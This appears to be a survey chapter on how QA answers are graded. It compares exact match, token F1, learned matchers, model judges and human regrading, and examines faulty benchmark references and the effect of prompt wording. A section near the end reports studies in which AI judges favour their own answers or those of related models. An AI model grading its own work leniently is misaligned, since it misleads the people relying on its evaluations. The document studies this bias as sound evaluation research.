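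## Human regrading of answers scored by exact match and word overlap

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match and token F1 with human grades on 301 random questions from NQ-Open, a test set of real Google searches with short lists of accepted answers. The causes of failure it found still apply, though the models it tested are now outdated.

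Twelve systems answered the questions, producing 1,490 distinct question–answer pairs. Two of the paper's authors graded each pair without knowing which system had written the answer or whether it was a reference answer, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), and a third person settled those. The researchers then added the accepted answers to the reference lists and scored every system again. Four of the twelve show the pattern:

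| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human | Exact match ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% | 0.18 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% | 0.45 |
| EMDR², which searches Wikipedia | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| DPR, which searches Wikipedia | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% | 0.78 |

The regrading only added accepted answers, so every answer that exact match had accepted still counted as correct. The last column is therefore the sensitivity of exact match, q₁, for each system. It varies more than fourfold, so exact match is effectively a different grader for each system. For InstructGPT without examples, exact match rejected 82% of correct answers, so measured risk would be at least that high even if every answer were correct.

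The first two rows are both InstructGPT. Including 64 examples in the prompt improved its score by 21 points under exact match but by about four under human judgement. Most of the exact-match gain presumably came from the model learning to answer in the terse style of the test set.

Human regrading also changed the rankings. InstructGPT without examples rose from last place to a tie for fourth, and InstructGPT with examples overtook EMDR², which had been first. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23 between exact match and human judgement and 0.37 between token F1 and human judgement.

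Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 pairs that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) gave the reference answer in other words. Another 20.6% gave a correct answer that was missing from the reference list, because the question had many possible answers, such as one asking for an example of an American government monopoly. In 15.0% the answer was more or less precise than the reference, and in about 14% the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

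They repeated the exercise on CuratedTREC, an older test set whose reference answers are regular expressions (patterns that allow variations in wording). Pattern matching still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, but it ranked the systems in the same order as human graders did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

### Deciding whether an answer is good enough

Kamalloo and colleagues' graders judged whether an answer was true. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) asked the narrower question of whether the answer could replace the reference. Under their asymmetric standard, an answer may improve on the reference by adding relevant information, but it may not leave out anything important or add anything misleading.

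Raters saw the question, a Wikipedia passage, the reference and the answer. They first decided whether the answer was completely different from the reference, and if not, whether it conveyed at least as much. If it conveyed less, they recorded whether it omitted something important or added something misleading. The paper reports 23,260 ratings, all of SQuAD answers that exact match had marked wrong. Raters accepted 55% of the answer-reference pairs.

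The overall effect on SQuAD scores was still modest, because the systems copied spans from a passage and the development set has about three references per question. Luke, one of the strongest systems, scored 89.8% by exact match and 96.8% by human judgement. Its token F1 rose from 87.3 with one reference to 95.0 with all of them.

Bulian and colleagues also showed that strict grading made a confidence-based method far too cautious. They used Luke's confidence scores to return a set of candidate answers just large enough to contain a correct one 90% of the time. The sets averaged 11.3 answers with the original SQuAD labels and 4.3 with the human ratings added. The sets were larger with the original labels because those labels marked good answers near the top of the list as wrong.

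Quiz organisers have dealt with this problem for decades. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, adapted rules from National Academic Quiz Tournaments (an American quiz organiser), the television show *Jeopardy!* and a 2020 competition for question-answering systems. They dropped the rules about pronunciation and the order of names, and kept seven:

- Widely known aliases pass.
- Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation.
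- A less detailed answer passes if it keeps what the question needs. If the reference for the location of the Eiffel Tower is "France", then "Europe" fails.
- Extra detail passes if it contradicts nothing.
- Sharing many words with the reference is not enough.
- Irrelevant or inaccurate answers fail.
- A correct answer passes even if the reference list omits it.

### Mistakes in both directions

The pairs below come from these studies and from *PEDANTS*, a follow-up to *CFMatch* discussed in the next subsection. The scores here follow the SQuAD script. Token F1 is the same whichever text in a pair is used as the reference.

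| Kind of difference | The two texts | Human grade | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "By labeling it satire" / "as being satirical" | correct | 0 |
| Different units | "50–140 cm" / "0.5–1.4 m" | correct | 0 |
| Full sentence | "1995" / "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | correct | 0.25 |
| Alias | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" / "B. R. Ambedkar" | correct | 0.33 |
| Extra detail | "Bergen" / "Bergen county, New Jersey" | correct | 0.40 |
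| Precision | "1960" / "July 4, 1960" | correct | 0.50 |
| Missing qualifier | "infrequent rain" / "rain" | incorrect | 0.67 |
| Wrong label | "group A" / "group B" | incorrect | 0.67 |
| Wrong terms | "NP is not equal to co-NP" / "P is not equal to NP" | incorrect | 0.83 |

Every wrong answer here scores higher than every right one, but these failures were hand-picked, and token F1 does better on ordinary answers. Li and colleagues graded 1,688 answers to ROPES, a reading-comprehension test, and compared their grades with token F1. Token F1 disagreed with their grades on 303 answers at a threshold of 0.3, 51 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.7. Exact match wrongly rejected 102 answers. A threshold of 0.5 was the best of the three on ROPES, but it may not be the best on another dataset.

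Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer unless the reference is wrong. The "group A" row shows a small exception. The script deletes the word "a", which reduces "group A" to "group", so the useless answer "a group" would count as an exact match.

People also disagree on some of these types. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as answers to when the 50th star was added to the American flag. Under the *PEDANTS* rules, "2021" is wrong when the question is when Joe Biden became president and the reference is "Jan 20, 2021". Both positions are defensible, and the choice would change the measured error rate of any model that tends to answer with only a year.

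### Matchers trained on human grades

Because regrading by hand is slow, Bulian and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to imitate their raters. The resulting grader, BEM, takes the answer, the reference and the question as one text and outputs the probability that the answer is equivalent to the reference, with 0.5 as the usual cutoff. On SQuAD answers that had failed exact match or that differed from a particular reference, BEM agreed with raters 89.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for token F1, or 82.9% with its threshold tuned. BEM also matched the researchers' judgement on 87% of 300 answers from NQ-Open.

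BEM did much worse on ROPES, where its grades differed from Li and colleagues' on 702 of the 1,688 answers. Often it had accepted opposites, such as "more" for "less", or related words, such as "Wednesday" for "Thursday". Bulian and colleagues had already noticed that BEM tends to accept added details, such as a middle name, even though a generative model may have invented them. Exact match would not have accepted an answer with an invented detail.

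CFMatch is a simpler method that uses logistic regression to classify an answer as correct or incorrect. Its inputs are the token precision, recall and F1, along with word weights for the question, reference and answer that count rare words more heavily. Its training data combined 9,090 of Bulian and colleagues' examples, the ROPES grades and 3,989 examples that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate the quiz rules. The trained classifier takes up less than a megabyte.

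CFMatch agreed poorly with experts. On 371 disputed *Jeopardy!* responses, it agreed with the final ruling 36.4% of the time, against 31.5% for exact match. A grader that accepted every response would have done better than both, since 68.5% of the responses were correct. The test is unusually hard because it consists of responses whose first ruling on the show was later reversed, but the result is still weak evidence that CFMatch had learned the rules.

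The learned matchers also disagreed. LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from Meta, scored 4% on NQ-Open by exact match, 52% by CFMatch and 83% by a BERT matcher. The 83% is hard to believe because it is higher than the score human graders gave any of Kamalloo and colleagues' twelve systems on their sample.

The same group's follow-up, *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), predicts the question type and the applicable rule before grading. It was more stable than exact match, but GPT-4 was the most reliable grader across the eight datasets tested. Grading 10,000 answers with GPT-4 cost about $120 and took about 140 minutes, compared with one minute for PEDANTS on an ordinary processor.

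Prompted model judges have since become the usual choice for short factual answers. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses GPT 5.4. But some tests that ask short questions about images still use automatic string-based scores, and *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined them. On one of these tests, ST-VQA, a model judge accepted 47.7% of the answers from InternVL3, an open-weight model, that the official scorer had marked wrong. The result resembles earlier findings, although no person checked the judge's verdicts as Kamalloo and colleagues did.

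### When the reference answer is at fault

Kamalloo and colleagues' automated graders accepted most of the correct paraphrases that exact match had rejected, but they did about as badly as exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong.

Some reference answers are wrong. One in NQ-Open named K'iche' instead of Mestizos as the largest ethnic group in Mexico. Others are out of date. If a list of the Golden State Warriors' championships stops at 2017, the correct answer "2022" is marked wrong. Some references include only a few of many right answers, and some questions are ambiguous ("when does the next episode of iZombie air?").

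OpenAI tried to exclude all of these from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. As Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe, two people had to reach the same answer independently before a question could stay. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and a model judge marked 56 of those answers wrong. When the researchers read all 56, they found that:

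- 15 were correct answers that the judge had wrongly rejected;
- 13 were real mistakes by the third person, such as giving only the year when the question asked for the month as well;
- 28 exposed faults in the question or the reference.

This suggests that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Some are ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that could mean driving or flying distance. Others have two right answers, or reputable sources disagree on the answer.

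Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. Most of the cuts had nothing to do with wrong answers:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 |
| Very similar to another question | 431 |
| Source website restricts AI crawlers | 809 |
| Balancing topics and types of answer | 637 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources (non-numeric answers) | 101 |
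| Sources did not support the numeric reference within 5% | 44 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

The two rows about ambiguity and conflicting sources add up to 145 of the 1,218 questions that reached that stage, or 12%. That is four times OpenAI's estimate, but it shouldn't be applied to the whole of SimpleQA, because at earlier stages Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all got wrong. Every good model will appear to get a question wrong if its reference answer is bad, so this preference also favored faulty questions.

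They also repaired some of the references they kept. They checked dates against the sources and corrected those that were more or less precise than the question required. They gave many numeric references an explicit range, because the original instructions had required answers to match to the last significant figure. Of 201 numeric references they classified, 84 allowed an error of about 1%, 12 allowed about 5%, and 89 still required an exact match. The remaining 16 were identifiers, codes or data errors. Some of these tolerances are generous. For example, one question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but any answer within 5% of 2,111,578 is now marked correct.

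Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which averages its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0 to 56.5 after the 145 removals and to 58.4 after the ranges were added. Removing easy questions then lowered it to 55.6. Two versions of a benchmark can therefore give similar headline scores even when grading errors shift one of them by several points.

Other recent audits found similar problems at very different rates. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. From samples of 250 questions, they removed 66 from HotpotQA, 86 from SQuAD 2.0 and 41 from DROP, mostly because nobody could list all the acceptable answers. They also corrected a few other references. Experts checking *IslamicTurathBench*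 (2026) before its release corrected 112 questions (3.2%) and revised 78 reference answers in the process. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) repaired questions and references in two tests about images and found that the repairs could reverse the ranking of methods, with the same models and images.

### Why bad references matter most at low coverage

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, and that 3% of the references are faulty, so correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. The faults add only about 21 false errors to the 300 real ones. But if just two of the model's 200 most confident answers are wrong, the faults add about six false errors to those two, so three quarters of the measured errors in that group are false.

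The third person in the SimpleQA check is an example of this. A careful human with access to sources is a fair stand-in for a system that rarely errs. That person's measured error rate was 5.6%, but only 13 of the 1,000 answers were real mistakes. The other 43 apparent errors came from the judge or the test set. Vendrow and colleagues used a language model to excuse answers that differed only in wording, then attributed 91% of the models' remaining apparent errors on HotpotQA, 82% on SQuAD 2.0 and 77% on DROP to the benchmarks.

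Declining more questions doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of grading errors. If a model has learned the right answer well, it will give that answer with high confidence even when the reference is wrong. The correct answer is then marked wrong near the top of the confidence ranking, where errors raise AURC the most. Ambiguous questions may be different, because having two possible readings might lower the model's confidence and lead it to decline.

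Two small audits fit this account. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* found three wrong reference answers in a sample of 50 questions, and the grader had marked the model wrong on all three. Every reference answer was right in a second sample of 50 questions, each of which at least one version of the model had answered correctly. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit a medical multiple-choice test. Claude flagged 59 of 94 questions that all twelve models had missed and on which at least eight had chosen the same answer instead of the one in the key. However, nobody with medical training confirmed the flags, and models can share a misconception.

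Checking the marked errors among a system's most confident answers takes little work because there are few of them, but it finds only false rejections. If a model and a reference repeat the same mistake from the same web page, the answer is marked correct and the check misses it. Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound for this reason.

### Small samples, old models and disagreement

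Human regrading can show whether a grader's mistakes are large, what causes them and whether they change a ranking, but it is much less precise about small differences. The jump from 12.6% to 71.4% in Kamalloo and colleagues' study is far too big to be chance, but InstructGPT's lead over EMDR² is only about eight questions out of 301. At 20% coverage, the same sample would contain only 60 answers, and even if people found no errors among them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

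Most of these studies also looked mainly for false rejections. Bulian and colleagues collected ratings only for answers that exact match had marked wrong, and the 2026 image study applied its model judge only to answers officially scored as errors. We therefore know a good deal about how often string matching rejects right answers, but less about how often it accepts wrong ones.

The systems are also old. BiDAF, one of Bulian and colleagues' systems, dates from 2016, and InstructGPT was already out of date when GPT-4 appeared in 2023. The q₁ values should not be applied to current models, because they depended heavily on answer length, as the two InstructGPT rows show, and newer models differ in how long their answers tend to be.

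Human grades also contain errors. Kamalloo and colleagues' two graders disagreed on 13.6% of the NQ-Open pairs and on 8.0% of those from CuratedTREC, whose creators had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions. When two of Bulian and colleagues' raters graded the same example, they agreed 92% of the time. A third grader can settle a disagreement, but the majority may still be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found a case in *MMLU-Redux*, an expert correction of a popular test, where the expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When a system's true selective risk is 2%, disagreements at these rates can easily outnumber its errors, so the measured risk depends partly on the written rules for settling them.

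## Experiments on model judges: criterion, prompt and model

A model judge can apply one written rule to thousands of answers, but somebody has to write the rule, and different models may apply the same rule differently. Valjakka and colleagues tested both problems by having seven model judges grade the same 900 answers under three main prompts, then comparing the grades with a person's.

The 300 questions were split about equally among three test sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception). Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One annotator marked all 900 answers as hallucinated or not, and a second independently marked 300 of them. The two agreed on 271 of the 300, which gives the kappa of 0.808 mentioned earlier. By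 the first annotator's labels, 38% of Gemma's answers, 45% of Llama's and 51% of Mistral's contained a hallucination. Answers without a hallucination count as correct here, including refusals and vague answers.

### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

Valjakka and colleagues define the two criteria by treating an answer a as a set of claims and comparing each claim c with the reference answers R. Both formulas give 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 otherwise:

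faithfulness: y(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]

factual correctness: y(a, R) = 1[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

An answer is hallucinated under the faithfulness formula if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. It is hallucinated under the factual formula if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

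Suppose again that the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference is "Mary Shelley". She was born in London.

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary Shelley" | 0 | 0 |
| "Percy Shelley" | 1 | 1 |
| "Mary Shelley, who was born in Paris" | 1 | 1 |
| "Mary Shelley, who was born in London" | 1 | 0 |

The criteria disagree only about the last answer, which is correct and adds something true. This disagreement matters because chat models rarely reply with just a name.

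Faithfulness is the right criterion for some tasks, such as summarising a document, where a true statement that is not in the document is still a fault. It causes problems when a benchmark is meant to measure whether answers are true, but its grader penalises them for saying more than a two-word reference does.

### The same answers under two prompts

Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination is any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and the judge must not use outside knowledge. The factual prompt includes a short decision tree and an explanation that a detail can be missing from the reference without contradicting it. A third prompt extends the tree to cover references that are non-answers, such as "I have no comment".

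The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels under the faithfulness prompt, followed by its kappa under the factual prompt.

| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
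| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

The factual prompt did better in 19 of the 21 comparisons, and both exceptions involve Llama-3-8B as the judge. The extended prompt did not consistently improve results further.

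The reported error counts imply very different hallucination rates for Mistral's 300 answers. The annotator marked 147 of these answers correct and 153 hallucinated.

| Grader | Hallucination rate | Correct answers rejected (of 147) | Hallucinated answers accepted (of 153) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 51% | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 99% | 144 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 89% | 117 | 2 |
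| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 54% | 28 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 59% | 40 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual prompt | 54% | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 52% | 24 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 13% | 2 | 117 |

A paper could therefore report that Mistral hallucinates in either 13% or 99% of its answers, using a model judge and the same answers and references in both cases.

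GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two most capable judges in the study, behaved very differently under the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly everything that went beyond the reference, as the prompt literally requires, while Claude's grades were close to those it gave under the factual prompt. Claude may have agreed better with the annotator because it followed the instruction less closely than GPT-5.4 did, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause. It does show that a more capable judge won't necessarily apply the criterion the researcher intended.

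Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem and accepted 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations on real answers. It also reversed the order of the three models. The annotator's labels put Gemma first, Llama second and Mistral last, while Llama's grades gave Mistral the lowest hallucination rate (13%), followed by Llama (21%) and Gemma (22%). Before this, Valjakka and colleagues had given all seven judges six simple test cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one, and every judge graded all six correctly under the factual prompt.

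### What the error rates imply for selective risk

Claude's 52% is close to the human 51% because its 24 false rejections and 20 false acceptances nearly cancel. As the algebra for constant error rates showed, such mistakes stop cancelling when the system declines its doubtful answers. Claude rejected 16% of Mistral's correct answers. If it did so at every confidence level, no threshold could bring Mistral's measured risk below about 16%, however few mistakes remained. The corresponding limits would be 10% for Llama and 7% for Gemma, which would also bias the comparison between models.

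Across the three models' answers, switching from the faithfulness prompt to the factual prompt cut GPT-5.4's false rejections from 381 to 76, out of 499 correct answers. Its false acceptances rose from 4 to 47, out of 401 hallucinated answers. At these rates, a true selective risk of 2% would be measured as about 77% with the faithfulness prompt and 17% with the factual prompt. The second estimate is much closer, but still too inaccurate to be useful.

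False acceptances rise under the factual criterion because the judge has to assess whether added details that the reference doesn't contain are true, whereas the faithfulness criterion only requires it to compare two texts. For those details the judge relies on what it learned in training, so it will sometimes accept an invented birthplace.

### Was it the criterion or the longer prompt?

The factual prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which might have helped by itself. To separate the effect of the criterion from that of the prompt's length and structure, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree and a short factual prompt without one. GPT-5-mini then graded all 900 answers with each of the four prompts in a single shuffled run.

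| Criterion | Prompt | Kappa | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | short | 0.41 | 266 | 13 |
| Faithfulness | structured | 0.31 | 317 | 15 |
| Factual correctness | short | 0.71 | 60 | 67 |
| Factual correctness | structured | 0.74 | 56 | 60 |

Switching the criterion changed about 30% of the labels with short prompts and 34% with structured ones. Adding the decision tree to the factual prompt changed only 4% of them, and the small gain in kappa could be due to chance. Adding it to the faithfulness prompt reduced agreement, presumably because the judge then applied the unwanted criterion more strictly.

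The short factual prompt includes a one-sentence rule that information missing from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true. For GPT-5-mini, adding this rule helped far more than the decision tree did.

### Added detail and answer length

If true additions cause the false rejections, deleting them should turn many rejections into acceptances. Valjakka and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to shorten each of the 140 answers that both annotators had marked correct to its core answer. The model could delete words but not add, change or reorder them. People then checked whether each shortened version still gave the same final answer. Two did not, which left 138.

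The deletions shortened the average answer from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini graded both versions under the faithfulness prompt, and its false rejections fell from 73 (52.9%) to 32 (23.2%). One original answer correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra, then added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The judge rejected that answer but accepted the version without the addition.

In total, 45 answers changed from rejected to accepted and 4 changed from accepted to rejected. Added detail therefore caused many of the false rejections, but 28 answers were rejected in both versions. Some of those may still have contained extra detail, because the checkers confirmed only that the core answer had been kept.

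Under the factual prompt, the three judges that agreed best with the annotator (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) still did worse on longer answers. They disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20–23% of the 258 answers that had hit the length limit and stopped mid-text.

| Compared with the first annotator | Kappa on complete answers | Kappa on cut-off answers |
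|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual prompt | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 0.79 | 0.56 |

These judges agreed with the annotator almost as well as a second person did when answers were complete, but much less well when answers were cut off. Length may not fully explain the difference, because three quarters of the cut-off answers came from TruthfulQA, where the two people also agreed less (kappa 0.69).

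Length can therefore still cause a mutual bias when a model judge grades the answers. A good prompt reduces this problem compared with token F1, but nothing in these results suggests that it eliminates it.

### How the older graders did on the same answers

Valjakka and colleagues also graded the 900 answers with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the entailment model described earlier. For each of the two similarity scores, they chose the threshold on two thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third, rotating the thirds until they had covered every answer.

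| Grader | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 | false acceptance |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 | varies by model |
| Entailment, cut at 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | false rejection |

All of these kappas are well below those of the best judges. The entailment model rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers because it applies the faithfulness criterion almost exactly as the formula states. Using the human labels to choose its threshold raised its average kappa to only 0.33, and the best threshold was 0.01.

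The tuned ROUGE-L cutoffs were low, at 0.07 for Llama and Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral. The hallucination-detection papers that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed mostly used 0.3 or 0.5. Those values are too high here because F1 penalizes length so heavily that a correct 48-word answer gets only 0.08 against a two-word reference. A cutoff low enough to accept that answer also accepts many wrong answers that share a word or two with the reference, which explains why ROUGE-L's mistakes were mostly false acceptances.

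### How far these results carry

All the questions were in English with short references, and the models that answered them have only seven to nine billion parameters. Larger models write different answers and add different details, so neither the 99% nor the 59% should be taken as a typical error for GPT-5.4. The drop between the two prompts is much too large to be chance, but the differences between the best judges could be. With 300 answers per model, a kappa of 0.78 against 0.76 does not show that one judge is better.

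The researchers scored the judges against one annotator's labels for all 900 answers. A second annotator labelled 300 of these and disagreed on 29, and the researchers did not settle those cases before scoring. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are therefore likely to be the first annotator's. Labelling errors hardly affect the 381 false rejections, but they could account for a good part of the 112 mistakes that Claude made under the factual prompt.

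### Judging without a reference answer

All of these judges had a reference answer to compare with. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how much worse a judge grades without one. They call grading against a reference "answer matching" and grading without one "LLM-as-a-judge".

Chandak and colleagues' clearest comparison uses the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered them, and a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent supplied the true grades. The researchers used Scott's π to measure agreement. It differs from kappa only in how it calculates the agreement expected by chance, which for π is pₑ = m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of the shares that the two graders mark correct. Kappa equals π when both graders mark the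 same share correct and is slightly higher otherwise. The researchers chose π because they did not want to reward a grader for getting the overall accuracy wrong.

| Method | Agreement with the true grades (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

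Qwen2.5-7B got about half the problems right, so a π of 0.72 means that DeepSeek V3 misgraded roughly one answer in seven without the reference. With the reference, it misgraded about one in a hundred. Qwen3-1.7B, which is several hundred times smaller, was much more accurate with the reference than DeepSeek V3 was without it.

Chandak and colleagues' explanation is that a judge without a reference nearly has to solve the problem itself, while a judge with one only has to recognise an equivalent answer. One exception is a question that asks for any graph containing a cycle, because checking for a cycle is easy but checking whether the answer matches a reference graph can be very hard.

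They then tested model judges on natural-language answers from four larger models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult multiple-choice tests, with the options removed. Two of the researchers graded the answers by hand. They kept only questions that were specific enough to answer and had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent models given the reference answer agreed with one of the human graders about as well as the other human grader did. Frontier models without the reference agreed less, and more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers.

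These agreement figures are higher than those of Valjakka and colleagues partly because the task was easier. Many of the remaining questions were scientific or mathematical, and few were about law, psychology or history. For reasoning models, the grader saw only the final answer. The human graders also judged whether the answer matched the reference, without having to check a paragraph of additional claims. The 0.98 figure is good evidence that a judge can recognise an equivalent mathematical answer, but it doesn't show that the same judge can grade a chatty answer to a trivia question.

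The low score for ordinary multiple choice in the table is partly due to clues in the options. A small model trained on the answer options without the questions picked the right option on 41% of MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%.

### Judges that favour their own models

A judge may also grade its own answers, or those of related models, more leniently. This leniency is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality.

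*Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model to control for answer quality, and finds that judges' bias towards their own answers varies a lot between models. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. A medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), compares how a model ranks its own answer with how other judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in under 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

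Those results mostly concern rankings and quality scores, where a judge has room for taste. A reference answer leaves less room, but the evidence on whether it removes the bias is mixed:

- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tests models that handle images, found self-preference both with and without references. Supplying references changed its size significantly in most cases.
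- Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference among the three models they compared as graders with references, and the ranking of the tested models barely changed between graders.
- In the data of Valjakka and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B under the factual prompt accepted 33% of its own hallucinated answers, 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. Llama-3-8B accepted 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Neither was most lenient towards itself, but the comparison doesn't control for length or difficulty, and the researchers do not treat it as evidence that self-grading is unbiased.

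Comparisons between models on *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, stayed stable under different judges, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. This is somewhat reassuring, though the test uses a different kind of grading.

Self-preference would distort a comparison between two models by lowering the measured risk of the one related to the judge. It could also distort a comparison between two confidence scores for the same model's answers. If the judge were equally lenient towards all of that model's answers, the scores would on average keep their order. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of bias towards related models, cites earlier work that links self-preference to how probable the judge finds the text, which is nearly what a confidence score based on token probabilities measures. A judge from the same family as the answering model could then wrongly accept the answers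 that such a score ranks highest, making the score look better than it is. This remains a conjecture when the judge grades correctness against a reference answer, but using an unrelated judge is a simple precaution.

### Repeat runs and shared mistakes

Model judges don't always give the same grade twice. GPT-5-mini graded all 900 answers again in the test that separated criterion from prompt structure, which gives a rough measure of this variation. Its mistakes went from 270 in the original run to 279 under the faithfulness prompt, and from 124 to 116 under the factual prompt. The measured hallucination rate of any one model moved by at most 2.7 percentage points. More individual grades may have changed, since opposite changes cancel out in the totals, but the totals moved very little compared with the effect of the criterion. Chandak and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero to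 limit this variation.

Running the judge again, or averaging over several judges, helps with mistakes that differ between runs or judges. It doesn't help with mistakes that all the judges make. Under prompts that asked for factual correctness, the OpenAI and Anthropic judges agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.78 on average, and no pair was below 0.719. Their average agreement with the annotator was lower, at about 0.71. (The 0.78 seems to include GPT-5-mini under two similar prompts, which would raise it somewhat.)

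Based on the published error counts, if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had disagreed with the human labels independently of each other, the kappa between them would have averaged about 0.54 over the three sets of answers. Their actual kappa was at least 0.719, so they must often have disagreed with the labels on the same answers.

There are two likely explanations when judges agree with each other but not with the annotator. Models trained on similar text may have learned the same false details, so both judges could be wrong. Or the annotator may have been wrong and the judges right. People would need to regrade these answers to tell the two explanations apart.

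## The same answers and confidence scores under different graders

Researchers who compare confidence scores mainly want to know which is best, but graders disagree about which answers are correct, and that can change the ranking. Three studies from 2025 each kept the answers and confidence scores fixed, graded the answers in several ways and recalculated the AUROCs. The ranking of the scores changed in all three, largely because answer length affects many scores and many graders.

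### Which graders researchers have used

Ielanskyi and colleagues list the evaluation methods of 14 papers published between 2020 and 2025, 11 of which tested question answering. Five of the 14 used a version of ROUGE, and five used a model judge, sometimes alongside token F1. Two used human labels, one for translation and one for fact verification. The other two used token F1 and BLEU, a word-overlap score for machine translation.

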